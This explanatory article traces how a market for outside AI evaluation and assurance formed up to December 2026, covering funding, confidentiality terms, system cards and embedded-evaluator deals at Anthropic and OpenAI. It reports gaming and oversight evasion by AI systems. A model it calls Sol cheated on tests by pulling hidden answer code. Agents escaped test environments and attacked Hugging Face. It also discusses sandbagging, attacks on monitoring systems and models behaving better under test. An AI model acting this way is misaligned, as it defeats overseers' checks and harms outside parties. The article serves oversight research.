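# How a commercial market for third-party AI evaluation and assurance formed

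## What is third-party AI evaluation and assurance, and who pays for it?

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or of its developer's practices, by an organisation that neither built the model nor uses it. AI assurance is the UK government's broader term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. It covers tests, software tools, consulting, audits and certificates. Organisations that sell evaluation or assurance range from non-profits with a few dozen staff to large professional services firms. Their customers include frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), governments, and deployers (organisations, such as banks, that use AI systems they did not build).

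Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations from 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. 68% of the evaluations were internal. Outside evaluation is limited, and the same evaluators work with several developers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for paying outside evaluators because developers cannot foresee every risk their systems create, and because a company racing to release a model has reasons to hurry its own safety team. Many of the co-authors work for evaluation organisations and have a stake in the market's growth, but the conflict of interest they describe among developers is real. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, is more guarded, saying that outside assessments may help confirm safety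 claims and add expertise "where appropriate", as a supplement to internal teams.

### The basic terms

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model or of the organisation running it. A scored test of a model's virology knowledge is an example. Verification is narrower and means confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training.

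In red-teaming, people play the attacker and try to get past a system's safeguards or make it misbehave. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, distinguishes red-teaming from third-party assessment in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Red-teaming stress-tests particular safeguards in detail, while third-party assessments supply evidence for claims about what a model can do and how well its protections work. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack proves much less, because the system may be capable of worse behaviour than testers found.

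An auditor examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, then reports whether the claims are accurate or whether the organisation meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to rest on deep access to confidential information, and they wrote in January 2026 that such audits did not yet exist. The closest example they gave was an outside review of a risk report from the developer Anthropic, and they placed that review on the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

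The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) breaks it into three steps: gathering data on how a system works, assessing the risks against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the result to people who need it. According to the guide, "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and by that test some of what firms now sell as AI assurance is advice.

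Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or person meets specified requirements, according to the American National Standards Institute's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*. Accreditation is a formal statement that the certifier, or a testing laboratory, is competent to do that work. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants accreditation, but in September 2025 none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

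Standards bodies also sort checks by who carries them out. For a kettle, the manufacturer's own safety test is a first-party check, a test by a shop chain considering stocking it is a second-party check, and a test by an independent laboratory is a third-party check. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, adds that the third party has no interest in transactions between the other two.

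Some AI researchers define these terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls in-house testing first-party, contracted testing second-party, and only independent testing third-party. A laboratory that OpenAI hires would be a second party under the paper's definitions but a third party under OpenAI's. Developers and most evaluators follow OpenAI's usage, so readers cannot tell from the label "third-party" whether the developer paid for a report. A paid evaluator that hopes for repeat business also does not clearly meet NIST's condition that a third party have no interest in the deal.

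### Two trades under one name

A small group of organisations tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment, a tendency to pursue goals nobody intended. METR, a non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Apollo Research focuses on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. Transluce emphasises testing a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Irregular works on cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, it runs capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target.

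These organizations are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field, including government institutes, had a few hundred full-time staff at the start of 2026, with 21 to 50 at METR and perhaps 15 to 20 at Apollo. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was larger than either, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI has been building that team since November 2023.

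The other trade is far bigger and mostly serves companies that use AI. The UK government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance, including AI developers as well as specialists. They sell technical tools for checking AI systems, along with consulting, training and procedures that help clients decide how to manage their AI. Many of the specialist firms' customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where managers are used to paying for checks. Most buyers want to protect their reputation.

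Business customers know some of these trades much better than others. In the survey behind the UK report, 98% of business leaders were familiar with risk assessments and 62% with bias audits, which look for unfair differences in how a system treats groups of people. Only 35% were familiar with red-teaming, a common method in frontier testing. Spending on "AI assurance" may therefore rise because banks are buying more governance software, even if no one has paid for another test of whether a model can help build a weapon.

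The two trades overlap somewhat. Frontier developers buy conventional security audits from the larger trade, and bigger contractors may move into the smaller one. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a race to become the accepted outside evaluators of advanced AI in the United States. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the top developers. The alternatives under discussion included businesses that already evaluate AI for clients, as the defence contractor Booz Allen does.

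### Where the money comes from

The developer being assessed is the most obvious payer. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as direct payment or free use of its models, whatever the results. Some assessors decline the money. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

METR relies mainly on donations instead, as do several of its peers. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress and runs a hard mathematics benchmark, lists its donors on its *Funders* page. The largest single gift listed is $22.7 million of general support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Governments pay for outside expertise and also run their own tests. Deployers can buy services such as algorithm and dataset checks from BSI, the British standards body, which the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance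 roadmap* (2025) uses as a case study.

| Who pays | What the money buys | A present example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer under assessment | Tests of unreleased models, reviews of its own methods, expert opinion | OpenAI offers payment or free model use to its outside assessors |
| A government | Technical advice, research, tests for its own use | The European AI Office has a contract with METR for help in assessing loss-of-control risks |
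| A deployer | Risk assessments, bias and compliance audits, monitoring tools, certificates | BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, in the UK government roadmap |
| An insurer or investor | Evidence for pricing a policy or an investment | The AI Underwriting Company's proposed standard, which Brundage and colleagues cite as a way to tie insurance terms to audits |
| A donor | Running costs and open research | Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI |

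The insurer's row has the least evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI assessment organisations were funded by philanthropy and developers, and listed payment by insurers as a foreseeable arrangement. Investors do use evaluation results, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists benchmark scores among the factors that guide venture capital and corporate investment. But investors can read public leaderboards for free, so they have little reason to commission a test unless the leaderboards lack the information they need.

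One organisation can also have several payers at once. METR's supporters include private foundations and the UK's AISI, and it also has a small European contract. Knowing who funds an evaluator in general is not enough to tell who paid for a particular report, or who supplied the access it required.

### One model, from training to a bank

Suppose a frontier developer is training a model called Heron. Its own staff test successive versions during training, which is first-party work. The developer might also hire outsiders to criticise its methods rather than repeat its experiments. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, when it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model with further training. Few organisations outside the large developers could have run that experiment, so the assessors reviewed OpenAI's evidence and recommended changes, some of which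 OpenAI adopted.

Shortly before release, the developer might engage SecureBio to test Heron's knowledge of biology, Irregular to test its hacking ability and Apollo to look for deception. The evaluators would sign confidentiality agreements and work fast, since they rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days. Some groups now do pre-release work routinely. SecureBio and METR, for example, both assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. AISI or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), might test the same version of Heron for its own government.

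After release, the developer also uses Heron inside the company, where customers can't see what it does. It might ask METR to review its written account of the risks, or to attack the systems that monitor Heron. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Other agreements that year also brought evaluators inside developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that an Illinois law will also require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028.

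Next, a software company builds a loan-assessment product on top of Heron. It wants to sell to banks, so it might pay a certification firm to check its management procedures against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An interested bank tries the product on old loan applications. This is a second-party check, which the bank's own staff can do.

Before launching the product, the bank hires a consultancy to assess the risks and an auditor to test whether it rejects similar applicants at different rates depending on sex or ethnicity. Later, the bank might rent a monitoring tool and pay for an annual compliance audit. Its insurer could ask to see the results before covering losses from bad lending decisions.

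By this point half a dozen outside organisations may have examined Heron or something built on it, but each has examined only part. The bias auditor does not know whether Heron can help a hacker, and SecureBio has not examined how it is used in lending. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited, but the bank cannot order that audit because only the developer can give auditors the access they need. If the developer updates Heron the following month, the bank may be relying on findings about a model it no longer uses.

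### Outline to December 2026

- 2022–23: Outside teams test early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI releases it in March 2023.
- November 2023: The UK government begins building its own evaluation team.
- November 2024: The UK government publishes its first economic analysis of the assurance market.
- November 2025: OpenAI publishes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers.
- December 2025: Eight organisations, METR and SecureBio among them, found the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards.
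- January 2026: Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launches AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI audits.
- July 2026: The governor of Illinois signs the audit law, SB 315.
- September 2026: Safety groups, contractors and start-ups vie to become America's trusted evaluators, as Curi reports.
- December 2026: The Illinois audit duty is still more than a year from taking effect.

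## How did developers' testing agreements create work for outside evaluators?

Outside testing of frontier models began informally. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals, a small team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team wanted to know whether the models could earn money, copy themselves to other machines and keep running without human help. It concluded that the versions it tested could not. ARC Evals left its parent organisation later that year and became METR in December.

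Such projects were rare at first. According to the list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR published its next model evaluation 17 months later, on GPT-4o in August 2024. By August 2026, it had published ten reports, including that one, on OpenAI and Anthropic models with the developer's cooperation, six of them in 2025. It had published another three on Chinese models whose developers took no part. The list is incomplete, as it omits a METR test of GPT-5.4 discussed in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

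Developers also recruited individuals. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to successive versions of the model for several months. OpenAI reported these figures in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a disclosure scheme for AI companies. At the end of 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next models (*Early access for safety testing*).

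### Promises that depended on testing

Meanwhile, governments were asking developers for commitments on testing. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would test the security of new systems before release. The commitment did not specify how much access or time the outsiders should get, or who should pay them.

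At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed a further set of safety commitments. The funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) cites them as an example of "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to pause training or tighten security if a model reaches some level of dangerous ability. Such a promise only works if somebody measures that ability accurately, so every developer that adopted such a policy needed recurring tests.

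METR helped create the need for capability testing by prototyping a policy under which a developer's safeguards grow with the measured capabilities of its models. Many developers later adopted similar policies. By February 2025, according to METR's *Updates*, at least eight companies had published safety policies for frontier models, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

None of this required developers to use outside evaluators. OpenAI says it uses them mainly because they keep the company from just confirming what it already believes and make its results easier to trust. As developers published more about their own risk assessments, they also began asking outsiders to review those assessments. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "confirmation", where an assessor checks how the developer ran its tests and whether the conclusions follow. In October 2025, METR published reviews of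 OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments and of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports followed in spring 2026.

By January 2026, at least one evaluator was planning for a much larger business. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and raised money from investors. Apollo was describing demand for its own services, and it gave no sales figures.

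### From scoping to publication

The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group on June 26, 2026, show how an engagement now runs.

The developer first decides what it wants tested and by whom. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees, because they hold the models, logs and data that evaluators need. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, hacking, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone on long tasks. It also asked individual biologists to try their own scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and to score how much it would help a novice.

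Scoping also includes agreeing on what a test should establish. OpenAI advises evaluators measuring a model's maximum capability to give it the best available tools and a realistic budget. A fair comparison between two models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. The evaluator may keep control of the methods. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of Sol, but SecureBio's staff chose how to test it.

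The evaluator then signs a confidentiality agreement. In excerpts from these agreements that OpenAI published in 2025, the evaluator, called the "Supplier", must keep secret any unreleased models, their output, its own work product and the contract's terms. It may use its results for non-commercial research if OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication. In another excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

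Keeping these secrets takes organisation. METR (2026) says it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and makes a separate copy of its code for each evaluation. Only researchers on the project can see the model's output. METR tells staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they do have access to. It runs mock questioning sessions for new employees and pays for annual security tests. A new evaluator would probably need many of these precautions before a developer trusted it with an unreleased model.

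Next, the developer provides access. For Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version without the usual refusals, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide and answered a questionnaire about risk. It gave SecureBio several successive versions and switched off its biological content filters for the tests.

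Many evaluators get less than this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited access, limited information and short deadlines often make outside evaluations less rigorous. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. Even Sol's testers worked through an external interface, as outside evaluators mostly did before the embedded assessments of 2026.

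Then the testing starts, and it does not always work. METR set out to estimate Sol's time horizon: the length of software task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such cases:

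| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not allow full automation of AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

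SecureBio got clearer results. It ran four tests of biological knowledge and three of practical computer work in biology, and its scientists also questioned the model by hand. Sol scored higher than every human expert on all four knowledge tests. The railfree version could also design genetic sequences that evaded a commercial screening system, using a method that SecureBio described as known and inconvenient in practice. The ordinary version refused that task.

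Before METR could publish, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review covered confidential material, not conclusions about safety, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information. METR told readers about this and advised them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

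METR published its summary on June 26, the day of the limited release, and OpenAI published its system card on July 9. SecureBio tested Sol again after the limited release, this time with the safeguards in place, and found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts. The best models refuse more than 90%.

METR had already negotiated better publication terms for a different kind of project. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, independently of any particular release. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets could be made public. METR sent the companies the public report a week before publication, but none of them had the right to approve it.

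The companies still kept much of the control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any of them could have left without readers knowing, as long as it did so before approving the use of its information. METR flagged redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admitted that the need for good relations with the companies affected some of its choices, including which redactions to contest.

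### Who gets paid

OpenAI offers evaluators payment or free model use, but does not disclose which ones accept or how much they receive. Evaluators don't disclose this either, partly because those that have agreed to keep their contracts with OpenAI confidential cannot publish their fees without permission.

METR and Apollo have published different policies on fees from developers. METR does not accept money from developers or donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has said the policy is meant to keep METR independent and trustworthy. She has also acknowledged the drawback that METR has to compete for staff with developers, who pay well. Donors have so far covered METR's costs, and METR says they committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Philanthropists seem unlikely to support every evaluator on that scale.

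The free access that METR accepts includes tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for use. METR spends them on research and engineering as well as on evaluations, so they subsidize its other work too, though METR doesn't state their value. An evaluator with too few tokens may also underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AISI raised the token limit in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million.

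Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) asks clients to pay fair market value and rules out any fee that depends on the findings. Apollo won't accept separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Apollo set these rules before it became a for-profit company with a product to sell. It now also builds tools for monitoring AI agents and is looking for customers among the companies that are furthest ahead in building or using such agents. Some of those customers could be developers whose models it tests, and the published rule on grants and investments does not mention product sales.

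For most other evaluators, the terms are undisclosed:

| Evaluator | Fees from developers | Free access or credits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses them | Accepts both, value undisclosed |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for market value, amounts undisclosed | Receives model access, credits undisclosed |
| SecureBio | Undisclosed | Received access to Sol, credits undisclosed |
| Irregular | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
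| Gray Swan | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Andon Labs | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

SecureBio and Irregular have both tested OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's general offer must have reached them, but that does not establish that either accepted payment. Gray Swan may have a different arrangement. Anthropic reports its new model's score on Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an AI system reads, but a developer can use an outside company's benchmark without hiring that company to evaluate its model.

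Some evaluators have tried to agree on common rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that the AI Evaluator Forum's proposed minimum conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal. SecureBio aims to follow the Forum's guidelines. Under a rule against result-dependent pay, Apollo could still charge fees and METR could still refuse them, so the rule would not resolve their main disagreement.

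### Outside testers in three system cards

By 2026, system cards regularly included sections for outside results. The section headings of three cards from that year name five outside organisations, two of them government bodies. The cards are Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

| Model | Testers named in headings | What they tested |
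|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | AISI, Apollo, Andon Labs | Behaviour, as part of the alignment assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April (cybersecurity chapter) | Irregular, CAISI, AISI | Hacking ability |
| GPT-5.6, July | AISI | Alignment, ease of monitoring, and safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, July | Apollo | Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests |

These counts are minimums. METR and SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, though its card gives neither a separate heading, so at least four organisations tested that model. The card also has a section on red-teaming by unnamed third parties. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 too, bringing its total to at least four. By mid-2026 developers were routinely using outside testers, but they kept returning to the same few. At least seven organisations were involved across the three cards, and AISI and Apollo were involved in all three.

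Some of the work is highly specialised. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a long simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business. For Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, it used a version in which several models compete at the same location and the least profitable is threatened with shutdown, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*. Few developers would have built this test themselves, and it may reveal ruthless behaviour that ordinary question-and-answer tests miss.

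The time spent on each test is much harder to establish. The headings give no durations, and neither METR nor SecureBio states how long it had with Sol. This omission is serious because finding no sign of deception in three days would be weaker evidence than finding none in three weeks, and readers can't tell how long the tests lasted. Reports could fix this with a single line giving the start and end dates.

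### What developers did with the findings

Commissioning a test does not commit a developer to act on the results. The largest attempt to find out what happens after a test is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

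The researchers classified a minority of those findings, 211, as adverse. Each of these concerned an identifiable model or developer and pointed to what might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk, and the researchers searched for a public response to each. To count, a response had to be a specific and proportionate measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. They documented some uptake by governments or other policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

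The 86% can include warnings that developers acted on. If an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards before release and the developer quietly blocks it, the case counts as having no documented response unless the developer publishes the fix and credits the finding. Confidentiality agreements probably make such cases more common. Deciding whether a response was proportionate also takes judgement, and the sample includes academic work that no developer commissioned, so the figure could be quite different for contracted tests alone. The Belfer Center researchers claim only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

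The result is still damaging for developers that present outside testing as a reason to trust them. They could publish their responses, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss when it recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and they recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published deal at length with what an evaluator may disclose, but they do not require OpenAI to respond to findings.

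## What did developers agree to when they brought evaluators inside in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The details shook the AI field and drew public attention to catastrophic risks, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and in September its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate.

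Outside testers had little chance of preventing the attack because they usually received a finished model shortly before its release, and the trouble at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this case to argue that outsiders need the same access as employees. Some of the worst risks arise while a developer uses a model internally. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

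Apollo had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it was already preparing to work as an embedded evaluator. But the argument predates that business opportunity. METR warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release and that testing them just before release did not adequately manage the risk.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". It proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, such as METR. The evaluators would check whether the developer was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

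Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge in full and rejects the comparison with banking. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The second objection is hard to answer, because a bank cannot revoke its regulator's authority after an unfavorable finding. An evaluator in METR's position can still embarrass a developer by publishing its findings, but it cannot make the developer change anything.

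Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on September 12. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle is that developers should get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly allow such a delay so that attackers do not learn of a flaw before it is fixed. The delay also gives the developer some influence over when bad news comes out, so its length matters.

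The companies also made a promise to the US government. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". As Anthropic words it, the promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a developer could keep it by hiring a laboratory to test a finished model for a week, which several developers were already doing.

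The difference became important in November, when OpenAI presented its first embedding agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers that claim plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

### Accenture's billion dollars, and Anthropic's

On September 18, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedding partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty is a British company founded in 2014. According to eWEEK's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026), it had more than 400 AI specialists when Accenture announced plans to buy it in January 2026, and it had already worked on safety with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

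Faculty's staff will red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic adds that many details are unsettled, and that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

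In the announcement, Anthropic and Accenture each said they "expect to invest at least $1 billion" in building evaluation capacity over five years. Reuters' headline, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), added the two sums and left out "expect", which makes the arrangement look firmer than it is.

"Expect" describes a plan, so neither company would break a promise by spending less. "Capacity" could include recruitment, training, software and computing power as well as evaluations. The sentence doesn't specify a yearly minimum or a number of evaluators or reports. Accenture could also spend much of its share on services it then sells to other clients.

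Adding the two sums may also count some money twice. Suppose Anthropic pays Accenture $10 million for a year's work, and Accenture uses $8 million of it to hire evaluators. The announcement's wording does not rule out Anthropic counting $10 million as investment in capacity and Accenture counting another $8 million, although only $10 million had entered the business.

Even so, the scale is new for this field. Spread evenly over five years, each company's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, far more than the $71 million that donors had recently pledged to METR. If Accenture spends even a modest part of its share on testing frontier models, it could employ more evaluators than the specialist non-profits do.

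Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and admits that this is not ideal. The company said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic's, so each company pays the other.

### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic said it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

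Anthropic says it wants to account publicly for its safety decisions, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors. It says the arrangement lets evaluators study that information privately and then publish their reasoning and conclusions. According to Anthropic, evaluators need expertise in how evaluations go wrong and should not hold shares in the company they assess.

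Anthropic's lack of a veto is valuable, but METR still cannot publish everything it learns, because Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. If METR found that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems missed a certain kind of sabotage, Anthropic could not stop it from publishing a critical report. But Anthropic could have confidential details of how the system failed removed, which would make it harder for readers to judge how serious the failure was.

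METR also began with fewer staff than Anthropic. Six people can look at only a few of the thousands of Anthropic decisions, experiments and model runs that might matter, so METR has to choose its questions well and partly depends on Anthropic's employees to point out where to look.

Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture as outside evaluators. In October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's attack. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

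### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Depending on the project, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). They may also talk to some of the staff responsible. The first projects focus on how models behave during training and inside the company, which earlier outside tests rarely covered.

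Apollo has the most detailed assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
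- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list questions it could not assess.

Apollo can also publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong. But the rule could also keep a correct warning private if Apollo cannot access the evidence for it. Apollo is still allowed to tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions.

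METR will study OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. METR will sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors, looking for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR chooses what to investigate within that one run, subject to agreed limits on access and resources.

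OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to another test of OpenAI's monitoring. In an exercise conducted before the pilots began and published in October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, METR reports.

Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own software to examine the insides of OpenAI's models and help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of this work, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz calls it contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much evidence of whether OpenAI is keeping its promises.

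Transluce has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). They can read raw chains of thought, many records from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

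Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which pays for computing power and provides devices and workspace. The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one of these models, which outsiders could not previously examine. If that model deceived its users and a released model did not, Transluce could publish only the reassuring result. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the research staff will read them.

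### The terms compared

The agreements differ in almost every respect, including who may publish what:

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Unclear | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | Unclear; spending plans cover five years | Pledged as ongoing | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks |
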